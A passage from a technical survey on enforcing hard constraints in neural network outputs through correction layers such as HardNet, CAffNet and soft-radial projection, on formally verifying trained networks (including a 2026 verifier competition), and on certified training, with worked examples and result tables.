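y′ = y − a · max(0, a · y − b)/‖a‖²

For example, a predictor forecasts three expenses of 3, 4 and 5 for a household with an income of 9, and total expenses must not exceed income. Here a = (1, 1, 1), b = 9 and ‖a‖² = 3. The total is 12, which is 3 too much, so the layer subtracts 3/3 = 1 from each expense and returns 2, 3 and 4. If the income were 14, the layer would return the forecasts unchanged.

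The correction takes only a few operations per output. If the true expenses obey the rule, it cannot increase the total squared error, by the projection inequality proved earlier. The formula also has a gradient almost everywhere, so developers can train the network with the layer in place.

Enforcing several rules at once is harder, because correcting one violation can cause another. Suppose expenses also can't be negative, and the forecasts are 0, 4 and 8. Correcting the total to 9 gives −1, 3 and 7, but raising −1 to 0 then makes the total 10. The closest valid forecast is 0, 2.5 and 6.5, but with many rules there is generally no simple formula for finding it. A computer then has to solve an optimization problem for every prediction, including every example in every training step.

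### HardNet

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give a direct formula for several linear rules. They put the coefficients of each rule in a row of a matrix A, so that the rules become l ≤ A·y ≤ u. The lower limits l, the upper limits u and A itself may depend on the input. The corrected output is

y′ = y + A⁺ · [max(0, l − A·y) − max(0, A·y − u)]

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. Since A·A⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying the formula by A shows that each violated rule ends up exactly at its limit, while the value of A·y for every other rule stays the same.

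If three forecast expenses must total at most 9 and the first must not be negative, HardNet changes forecasts of 0, 4 and 8 to 0, 2.5 and 6.5, which is the closest valid forecast. It changes 3, 4 and 5 to 3, 2.5 and 3.5, although the closest valid forecast is 2, 3 and 4. The first expense already satisfies its own rule, so HardNet leaves it unchanged and subtracts the whole excess from the other two. Because HardNet does not always return the closest valid output, the projection inequality does not apply.

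The formula requires at least one valid output for every input. It also requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so A cannot have more rows than there are outputs. A two-sided limit on the same quantity needs only one row. The household example breaks the second requirement if all three expenses must be non-negative, because the rules then need four rows for only three outputs.

Min and Azizan prove a universal approximation theorem for the layer under these conditions. If a class of networks can approximate every continuous function, then adding the layer gives a class that can approximate every continuous function that obeys the rules. The theorem assumes that the input domain is closed and bounded and that A varies continuously with the input.

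The proof compares errors before and after correction. Let f be the network and f₀ a target that obeys the rules. Since A·f₀ ≤ u, f can exceed an upper limit by at most the corresponding entry of A·(f − f₀), and the same holds for lower limits. Each of the two correction terms therefore has a length of at most ‖A⁺‖ · ‖A‖ · ‖f − f₀‖, which gives

‖y′ − f₀‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖ · ‖A‖) · ‖f − f₀‖

On a closed and bounded domain, the factor in brackets has a finite maximum, so making f close enough to f₀ makes the corrected output as close as desired. The factor can be very large if some rules are nearly dependent. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights.

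The table shows two of Min and Azizan's experiments. In one, networks learned a curve between −2 and 2, under limits that changed along the curve. They trained on 50 points, taken either from the whole range or only from the middle (−1.2 to 1.2). In the other, networks steered a simulated robot past two obstacles. DC3 is an earlier method that repairs outputs by repeated gradient steps.

| Network | Curve error, middle data | Curve error, full data | Robot's cost | Robot's largest violation |
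|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.85 | 0.04 | 422 | 158 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 0.05 | 480 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 0.04 | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0.06 | 519 | 0 |

With data only from the middle of the range, HardNet was much more accurate than the other networks because the limits give a lot of information where there are no data. At x = 2, for example, the true value is −2 and the rule requires a prediction of at most −1.5. With data from the whole range, HardNet was no more accurate than the other networks.

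Obeying the safety rule made the robot's cost 8 percent higher than training with a penalty did, and 23 percent higher than with the plain network. The rule required more than avoiding collisions, and the robot trained with a penalty also appeared to avoid the obstacles in the paths that Min and Azizan plotted.

They also trained networks to solve optimization problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet met all the constraints and came within 1.3 percent of a conventional solver's result. The network with a penalty was 8 percent worse than the solver and slightly violated all 50 equations. On the test set, HardNet took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for the penalty network and 1,182 for the solver. In the curve task, the layer raised the time for 401 predictions from 0.14 to 0.88 milliseconds.

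### More rules than outputs

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the limit on the number of linear rules. If the network's output breaks a rule, an added layer goes through subsets of the rules and, for each subset, computes a point where those rules hold with equality. It discards the points that break any other rule and returns the remaining point closest to the original output. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one point always remains if any output satisfies all the rules. A second network can shift each point along the boundary, so training can find a better valid output than the closest one. They also prove a universal approximation theorem.

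The number of subsets grows quickly. The household example with four rules has 14, but 20 rules on 10 outputs produce 616,665 subsets. A lighter version checks only single rules and the largest subsets, which leaves 8 in the household example and 184,776 in the larger one.

In an optimization task with 5 variables, 3 equations and 5 inequalities, CAffNet met every constraint and reached an average objective of −0.343, where lower is better. A conventional solver reached −0.349 and a network trained with a penalty reached −0.176. CAffNet took about 1.3 milliseconds per prediction, its lighter version 0.7, the penalty network 0.001 and the solver 26. Zhao and colleagues tested HardNet with more constraints than it allows, and it violated nearly all the equations.

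In a curve-fitting task like Min and Azizan's, CAffNet's mean squared error was 0.0020, compared with 0.0045 for a network with a penalty. Results varied so much between the five runs that this difference may be due to chance. When the networks steered a robot past three obstacles, CAffNet satisfied every constraint, while the penalty network violated 2.6 percent of them and hit obstacles. CAffNet's cost was about twice as high (862,000 against 438,000). These experiments did not include a network trained without any constraint.

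### Nonlinear rules

For curved limits, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, repeat a linear correction many times. At each step, they replace the rules by their linear approximations at the current output and compute

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ · r

Here r lists the current violations, J contains the slopes of the rules, and I is the identity matrix. The damping term ε is positive and shortens the steps, because a linear approximation is accurate only near the current point. The damping also lets the method work when there are more rules than outputs.

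Suppose the output is 3 and the rule is y² ≤ 4. The violation is 9 − 4 = 5 and the slope is 2 · 3 = 6. With ε = 0.3, the first step moves the output to 3 − 6 · 5/(36 + 0.3) = 2.174, and the next two move it to 2.010 and 2.0002. More steps bring the output as close to 2 as desired, but it never reaches 2, so the rule holds only to a tolerance.

Goertzen and colleagues prove that, with enough damping, the violations shrink exponentially if three conditions hold. The total squared violation must be smooth, the rules must not change too fast with the output, and the slope of the total must not be zero while a violation remains. The last condition fails for a rule such as y² ≥ 1 at y = 0, where the slope is zero and the correction does nothing. Their own test has such a point at the centre of an oval obstacle that a robot must avoid.

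In that test, a network planned ten steps for the robot, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. After HardNet++ had corrected each prediction 500 times, the plans violated the equations of motion by up to 0.058. Using a penalty instead left violations of up to 0.209, while DC3 satisfied these equations exactly but broke the obstacle rule by more. On average, the objective being minimized was 1.4 percent higher than a conventional solver's with HardNet++, 14 percent higher with DC3 and 25 percent higher with a penalty. Goertzen and colleagues do not report run times, but each correction requires solving a system of 80 linear equations.

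### Vanishing gradients and soft-radial projection

A correction layer can prevent gradient descent from fixing an error. With an income of 9, the layer for a single rule turns forecasts of 3, 4, 5 and of 4, 5, 6 into the same 2, 3, 4. Suppose the true expenses are 1, 2 and 3. The network ought to lower all three forecasts, but lowering them by the same small amount leaves the corrected output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and training on this example stops.

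HardNet has the same problem when the network is violating limits and only moving the output further inside them would reduce the loss. Min and Azizan think this is rare in practice, because other training examples still change the weights. In a small demonstration, adding a second example restarted training. They also suggest training without the layer at first, using a penalty to bring the outputs inside the limits.

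Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, design a layer that never maps two outputs to the same point. It works for any convex set of permitted outputs that has an interior. The developer picks an anchor point u₀ inside the set. For a network output u, the layer follows the straight line from u₀ towards u and stops at q, which is u itself or, if u is outside the set, the point where the line leaves it. The corrected output is

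u₀ + r · (q − u₀)

where r is a number below 1 that rises towards 1 as u moves away from u₀. Two different outputs on the same line therefore stay different.

In the household example, suppose the anchor u₀ is (1, 1, 1) and r = 0.5 + 0.5 · ρ/(ρ + 1), where ρ is the squared distance from u₀ to u. Forecasts of 3, 4, 5 become 2.31, 2.97, 3.62, which total 8.90. Forecasts of 5, 7, 9, which lie on the same line from the anchor, have a corrected total of 8.97. The gradient is now small but not zero. The disadvantage is that the corrected total never reaches 9, even for a household that spends its whole income.

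For m linear rules and n outputs, finding q takes about m · n multiplications. If the permitted set depends on the input, the layer may also need a new anchor for each prediction. Schneider and Kuhn prove that the layer preserves universal approximation.

One study compared correction layers on two tasks. In the first, a network divided money among 11 assets, with at most 25 percent in each, and the study measured the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by its variability. In the second, a network sent vehicles to 150 city zones, each with a maximum share of the fleet. RAYEN is an older layer that follows a line from a point inside the allowed region and stops at the region's boundary.

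| Layer | Sharpe ratio | Time (ms) | Demand served | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit per asset or zone | 0.65 | 0.34 | 84% | 0.34 |
| Closest valid point | 0.44 | 5.81 | 72% | 10.65 |
| DC3 | 0.25 | 8.44 | 84% | 17.15 |
| HardNet | 0.46 | 6.87 | 84% | 13.57 |
| RAYEN | 0.60 | 0.68 | 84% | 0.79 |
| Soft-radial | 0.70 | 0.76 | 84% | 0.89 |

Choosing the closest valid point gave poor results on both tasks, which fits the gradient explanation. But HardNet and RAYEN also map many outputs to the same point, and they did as well as the soft-radial layer in the second task, so the effect depends on the problem. The comparison is unfavourable to HardNet because these limits need one more row than there are outputs. Schneider and Kuhn had to add a further correction when testing it. They did not test a network trained with a penalty.

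### Correction during training and afterwards

A developer can also add a correction layer to a finished predictor. This requires no retraining, but training with the layer in place can give better results because the network can adapt to the correction.

Suppose a predictor outputs the same number c for every input. Half the inputs have a limit of 1 and a true value of 1. The other half have a limit of 10 and a true value of 5. Ordinary training gives c = 3, with a mean squared error of 4. Correcting the outputs after training changes them to 1 and 3 and reduces the error to 2. Training with the correction included gives c = 5, so the corrected outputs are 1 and 5 and the error is zero. The vanishing gradient helps here because it stops the inputs with the lower limit from lowering c.

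The difference can be larger when a predictor controls a machine. If an obstacle is in the way, the safe command closest to "drive straight to the goal" may be to stop in front of it. When Zhao and colleagues added their correction to an already trained network, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal, whereas the network trained with the correction brought the robot close to the goal. In Min and Azizan's robot task, a hand-designed controller corrected at every moment had a control cost of 948, compared with 519 for the network trained with HardNet (lower is better). That comparison is less direct, because the two controllers differed in more than the timing of the correction.

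Soft-radial projection is unsuitable for a finished predictor because it also changes outputs that already meet the constraints. With the settings above, it changes valid forecasts of 2, 3, and 4 to 1.97, 2.93, and 3.90.

### Rules that compare two inputs

All these layers correct one output at a time, using only the current input and the network's output, which is not enough to guarantee monotonicity. Suppose a glucose predictor forecasts 150 mg/dL at a dose of 1 unit and 160 at 2 units. Each forecast is plausible on its own, so a layer that receives only one of them cannot detect the violation.

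Correcting forecasts in pairs doesn't solve this, because the forecast for a dose would then depend on which other dose the user compared it with. Projecting this pair onto the rule gives 155 and 155, which changes the forecast at 1 unit from 150 to 155. But if the forecast at 3 units is 140, the pair of doses 1 and 3 needs no correction, and the forecast at 1 unit stays at 150.

One alternative is to keep the forecast close to a reference model M that obeys the rule. If f is always within δ of M, and x′ differs from x only by more insulin, then

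f(x′) ≤ M(x′) + δ ≤ M(x) + δ ≤ f(x) + 2δ

so more insulin can never raise the forecast by more than 2δ. A correction layer can enforce the limits M(x) − δ and M(x) + δ one output at a time. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022) tested conformance to a reference model on simulated glucose records. Ordinary networks and networks trained with multipliers broke the insulin rule by a large margin, whereas the networks constrained by the reference model broke it by almost nothing.

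The network can instead output the slope of the forecast with respect to the dose. A correction layer can keep each slope at or below zero, and adding up the slopes from zero to the chosen dose gives a monotone forecast. This requires many slope evaluations per prediction, and approximating the sum can introduce small violations.

*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) uses a network to estimate a machine's state from its sensors. When two different estimates receive the same sensor data, they must move closer together. This rule is linear in the network's outputs at the two states, so the paper develops a variant of HardNet that works on pairs of states.

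## Proving that a trained predictor meets its specification

The network designs in the previous section guarantee a rule for every setting of the weights. For an ordinary trained network, a verifier can try to prove the rule for that network's weights alone. It computes limits that the outputs cannot exceed anywhere in the input domain. If these limits are too loose to show whether the rule holds, it splits the problem into smaller pieces and computes new limits for each.

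### Interval bounds

The simplest verifiers track a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes

z = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and each hⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. To get the lower limit of z, the verifier uses lⱼ where the weight is positive and uⱼ where it is negative. For the upper limit it does the opposite. A ReLU then turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). All this takes only about twice the work of an ordinary prediction.

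The network f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x), with x between 0 and 1, always outputs 0, so it satisfies the rule that f(x) is at most 0.5. But each of the two units lies between 0 and 1, so the interval for their difference runs from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. Because the upper limit is above 0.5, the interval neither proves the rule nor shows that it fails. The interval is too wide because it is calculated as if the units could receive different inputs, which would allow one to be 1 while the other is 0.

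Splitting the domain at 0.5 solves the problem. Each unit lies between 0 and 0.5 when x is between 0 and 0.5, and between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0.5 and 1. In both cases, the difference between the units lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the rule holds on both halves and therefore on the whole domain.

Splitting the input range into pieces of width w gives an upper limit of w on f(x), so proving f(x) ≤ 0.01 would take 100 pieces. The rule f(x) ≤ 0 is also true, but no number of pieces would prove it. Splitting also takes much more computation when there are many inputs, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs gives about a million pieces.

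### Linear bounds

Tighter methods track how each unit depends on the input. A ReLU is called stable if its input z is never negative in the domain, so its output is exactly z, or never positive, so its output is 0. In the example both units are stable, so a verifier that works with formulas instead of intervals gets f(x) = x − x = 0 and proves even the rule f(x) ≤ 0 without splitting.

For an unstable unit, whose input ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

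α · z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. Suppose x now ranges from −1 to 1 in the same network. Then relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, so

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 0, the right side reaches 1, which is no better than the interval, but with α = 0.5 it equals 0.5 everywhere, which proves the rule. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes for a whole network. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

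Some verifiers instead track a geometric shape through the network. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses star sets, each made up of a centre plus weighted directions, with linear limits on the weights. In the example, the pair of inputs (x, x) is the centre (0, 0) plus a · (1, 1), with a between −1 and 1. This describes a diagonal line, whereas intervals would allow the whole square around it. At an unstable ReLU, the tool can split the star in two, which keeps the set of outputs exact, or enclose the result in one larger star, which is faster but looser.

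### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers combine bounds with splitting, in a method called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* describes a version that splits on ReLUs. Let p be a lower bound on the margin by which the network obeys the rule. In the example, that margin is 0.5 − f(x).

1. Compute p for the whole domain. If p is zero or more, the rule holds.
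2. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The unit is linear in each of them, so the bounds usually get tighter.
3. Treat each subproblem in the same way. Once p is zero or more in all the remaining pieces, the rule holds on the whole domain.

If the verifier finds an actual input that breaks the rule, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample. Many verifiers begin with a quick search for a counterexample, often by gradient descent on the margin.

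A single split is enough to find the exact output of the example network when x is between −1 and 1. If x is at least zero, f(x) = x − x = 0, and if x is negative, f(x) = 0 − 0 = 0. When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges can work better than splitting on ReLUs, and the verifier PyRAT uses one or the other depending on the problem.

Much research goes into visiting fewer subproblems. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. It records each combination of ReLU states that it has ruled out and skips other branches that contain it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* uses the fact that p nearly always rises with each split. Its method fixes several ReLUs at once, then searches back for the point where the proof first succeeds. On 500 image-classification problems, the method reduced the average time by 17 to 30 percent.

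### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every rule it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds on their own are sound but incomplete, as the example shows.

Branch and bound on ReLUs can be complete. Once a subproblem fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear there, and linear programming finds the smallest margin exactly. In practice a verifier has a time limit, so even a complete one often returns no answer.

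SobolBox is deliberately unsound. It evaluates the network at many well-spread inputs, searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports the rule as proved if no output it found would break the rule. Its developer acknowledges that these reports are not proofs, since the tool would miss a narrow violation between the sampled inputs.

### Why verification can be slow

A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states. Good bounds usually eliminate almost all of them in large groups, but no known method does this quickly for every network. For ReLU networks with linear rules, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

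The problem is in NP because linear programming can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists, given the state of every ReLU at that input. It is also at least as hard as any other problem in NP, because a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c".

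To encode it, write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause above fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The unit

relu(b − a − c)

outputs 1 in that case and 0 for the other seven combinations. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the second output adds up relu(a) − relu(2a − 1) over all variables. This sum is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 is therefore a solution to the logic problem.

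A method that settled all such queries in polynomial time could also be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, so typical ones may be easier, and it does not prove that even the hardest require exponential time. The 2026 edition of the verification competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them.

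### Two copies of a network in one query

To check monotonicity, a verifier can use two copies of the network f in one query, as Kushner and colleagues did for insulin. The first copy receives x, and the second receives the same input with one feature raised by d ≥ 0. The verifier then checks whether f(x) − f(x + d) can be positive. If it cannot, f never falls as that feature rises.

Take f(x) = relu(x), with x and x + d both between −1 and 1. Intervals allow each copy's output to be anything from 0 to 1, so the difference could be as large as 1. Linear bounds with α = 0.5 reduce this to (1 − d)/2, which is still positive when d is small. Splitting on the ReLU in each copy gives four cases:

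| First copy's ReLU | Second copy's ReLU | f(x) − f(x + d) |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | x − (x + d) = −d |
| off | off | 0 |
| off | on | −(x + d), which is not positive |
| on | off | impossible, since x + d is at least x |

The difference is never positive, so the verifier has proved that f is monotone. The proof depends on tracking that the two copies share the input x. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs that may need splitting.

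Ladner and colleagues report competition results showing that such proofs can succeed on real networks. One benchmark contains networks for databases and video streaming, with rules that include monotonicity, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of its queries. Another tests the monotonicity of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. All 50 of its queries had counterexamples, and four tools each found one for every query.

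### The 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, grouped into 24 benchmarks. Each query consisted of a network, a rule and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned none if it gave no answer, and lost 150 for an incorrect answer. On each benchmark, the organisers scaled the points so that the best tool received 100, which makes the highest possible total 2,400.

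| Tool | Score | Rules proved | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
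| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of the queries and Vibecheck 92 percent. Not every tool attempted every benchmark, so a low count may partly reflect missing support for some types of network.

The penalised answers include both false proofs and reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer traced many of its 955 penalties to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties, 86 came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers. The published totals do not separate the two kinds of error. False proofs are much more dangerous because users can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but have no such check for a false proof.

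Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months by vibe coding, or having an AI model write the program from instructions in ordinary language. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines several published techniques, including the slope optimisation of α,β-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that Wehbe and Bak think may be new. Only five tools, including Vibecheck, received no penalty. Bak helps organise the competition, as do developers of several other entries.

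### Network size and difficulty

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each. When Katz and colleagues first verified them, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 queries, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139.

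At the other extreme, the competition included VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters that classifies photographs. Its 18 specifications allow small changes to an image, ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved that VGG16 meets all 18. Most of the proofs took less than half a minute, and the three slowest took about 18 minutes each.

VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its rules cover only tiny regions around particular photographs. When the input hardly changes, most ReLUs are stable and need no splitting. The ACAS Xu rules cover large parts of the input space, which is feasible because there are only five inputs. Some of the competition's control tasks cover every state in a bounded region, with the controller and the machine's movement built into a single network. These networks have between two and six inputs,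 and three tools settled all 12 queries.

The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it computes its function. Since relu(z) − relu(−z) equals z for any z, a developer could replace a linear step with two ReLUs without changing the network's outputs. Both ReLUs are unstable whenever z can change sign, so the verifier may have to split on them. Relusplitter uses this method to make existing queries harder by turning stable units into unstable ones. On a benchmark of 120 queries built with it, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled every query, while PyRAT settled 78 percent and NNV 48 percent.

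Three traffic-sign classifiers were much harder to verify than VGG16, although they have fewer than 2 million parameters. Their weights and most of their internal signals can only be +1 or −1, so a small change in the input can flip a signal from one value to the other. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and no tool settled any of the other nine. Image classifiers trained for robustness also remained difficult, and α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 queries unsettled.

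### Transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input and use exponentials and division to convert scores into weights. Each of these operations needs its own bounds, and the errors in those bounds accumulate.

The competition's transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. The classifiers correctly classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images. An image's classification must not change when the colour values of its pixels each change by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images within 100 seconds each, and Vibecheck for 111.

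ACT reported proofs for all 200, in about a second each. This result needs independent confirmation. The designers had removed images for which a simple attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received penalties on two other benchmarks.

Larger networks can be feasible to verify if they have few inputs. Another benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters, including vision transformers, but each has only five inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of its 21 queries.

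In the competition's text tasks, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. Only the small network is verified, not the transformer. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. To build a rule, the designers reworded a sentence in many ways, converted all the versions, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The small network must give every point in the box the same class.

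α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these queries, proving 418 and refuting 662. But a proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces. The language model itself is not part of the proof. None of these results comes close to verifying a large language model, which has billions of parameters.

### Can a user trust the verifier?

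A bug in a verifier can make it report a false proof. The competition catches this only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same rule. On the image-generator benchmark, the organisers credited SobolBox with nine proofs, one more than any other tool, although it only samples inputs and so cannot prove that a rule holds for every input.

Two benchmarks test for bugs more directly. The designer of the 3-SAT networks knew in advance which 50 queries had counterexamples. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on that benchmark and CORA received one. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers planted where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it. Vibecheck, a program written largely by AI, received none on either benchmark. This is good evidence that it is sound, but a finite set of tests cannot prove it. α,β-CROWN's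 only penalty came on a SoundnessBench query that no other tool settled, so the cause is more likely an invalid counterexample than a false proof.

A safer approach is to have the verifier write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For linear constraints, this can rest on a theorem called Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction. In the example network, call the outputs of the two ReLUs h₁ and h₂. On the branch where x is at least zero, the constraints are

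h₁ = x, h₂ = x, h₁ − h₂ > 0.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h₁ − h₂ = 0, which contradicts the inequality. A checker only has to redo this arithmetic for every branch and confirm that the branches cover the whole domain, regardless of how the verifier found them.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for the proofs that the verifier Marabou produces. The 2026 competition did not require proofs that a program could check, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

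### Real arithmetic and deployed code

A small example shows how rounding in the deployed program can undermine a proof about real numbers. Consider the network

f(x) = relu(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0 and 5. In real arithmetic f(x) = x, so a verifier can prove that the output never exceeds 6. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent only every eighth whole number near 100 million. At x = 5 the sum rounds to 100,000,008, and the program outputs 8. The proof is correct, but the program breaks the rule.

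Networks with ordinary weights have much smaller rounding errors, which matter mainly when an output is very close to its limit. The result can also vary between software and processors, because they may add the same numbers in a different order. The verifier's own calculations have rounding errors too. Verifiers can prevent these errors from producing a false proof by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT protects against rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

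The competition's 2026 rules allow no tolerance on a counterexample's input, but some on its output. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on its input with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the specification without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output counts as a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise tools that reported a proof, so two contradictory answers can both go unpenalised. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the fixed program also rounds, so running it cannot establish the exact output.

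A developer can allow for rounding by proving a stricter rule. If the deployed program's output never differs from the real-valued network's by more than e, a proof that the network's output is at most 0.5 − e guarantees that the program's output is at most 0.5. Establishing e is difficult because the bound must hold for every input, and tests can measure the difference only at some of them.

Another option is to verify the program that implements the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 verification tasks written in C, including complete networks, and uses them to test eight general-purpose software verifiers. The largest networks have about 170,000 parameters, roughly 1/800 as many as VGG16.

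Developers sometimes round the weights after training to fit a network on a small device. A proof about the original weights does not cover the rounded ones, so Tumlin and colleagues prove a rule for all weights within a small range of the originals. They tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with changes to one layer as large as those from rounding to 8 bits. The method proved that 69 of 100 images would keep a safe classification, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Changing several layers at once makes the calculation much slower, and the method does not yet model the whole-number arithmetic that many small devices use.

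## Training predictors so that proofs succeed

A verifier often fails to prove a rule that a network may well obey. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. The rule was local robustness at a radius of 2/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under a strong set of attacks, which search for changes that break the rule, the network classified 73 percent of the test images correctly. But a verifier with ten minutes per image proved the rule for only 1.2 percent of the first 500 test images.

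Certified training makes such proofs easier by including a verifier's bounds in the training loss. Researchers judge the resulting networks by their standard accuracy, which is the share of ordinary test images they classify correctly, and their certified accuracy, which is the share for which a verifier also proves that the answer stays correct under every allowed change. After certified training, De Palma's network design had a certified accuracy of 64.4 percent on the same 500 images, but its standard accuracy was lower.

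### Bounding the worst loss

For a training image x with correct class y, the ideal loss is the largest loss at any x′ within ε of x. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to approximate it.

Adversarial training approximates the worst-case loss. It takes a few gradient steps that increase the loss, keeping the image within ε of x, and trains the network on the resulting image. The loss at this image, L_adv, is only a lower bound on the worst case, because a better search might have found a larger loss.

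Certified training approximates the worst loss from above. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is

ln(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y))

where sᵢ is the network's score for class i and the sum runs over the wrong classes. Interval bounds give each score a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ over all allowed changes. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses the worst of these limits:

L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l_y))

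No allowed change can raise a wrong score above uᵢ or lower the correct one below l_y, so L_IBP is at least as large as the worst loss. If L_IBP is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the sum is below 1, so every uᵢ is below l_y and the rule holds for that image.

For example, suppose the correct class scores 3 and two wrong classes score 1 and 0, which gives a loss of 0.17. An attack changes the scores to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.41. The intervals are 2 to 4 for the correct class, and 0 to 2 and −1 to 1 for the others, so L_IBP is 0.86. The worst loss is between 0.41 and 0.86.

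Minimising L_IBP also changes how a network computes its answers. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 1 + relu(x) − relu(x), with x between 0 and 2. As in the earlier example, the intervals are too wide. They allow a lead anywhere from −1 to 3, although it is always 1, and this raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31. Training can reduce the loss by shrinking the two units that cancel. This does no harm here, but in a real network a small difference between two large signals may help to tell a cat from a dog.

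### Mixing weights

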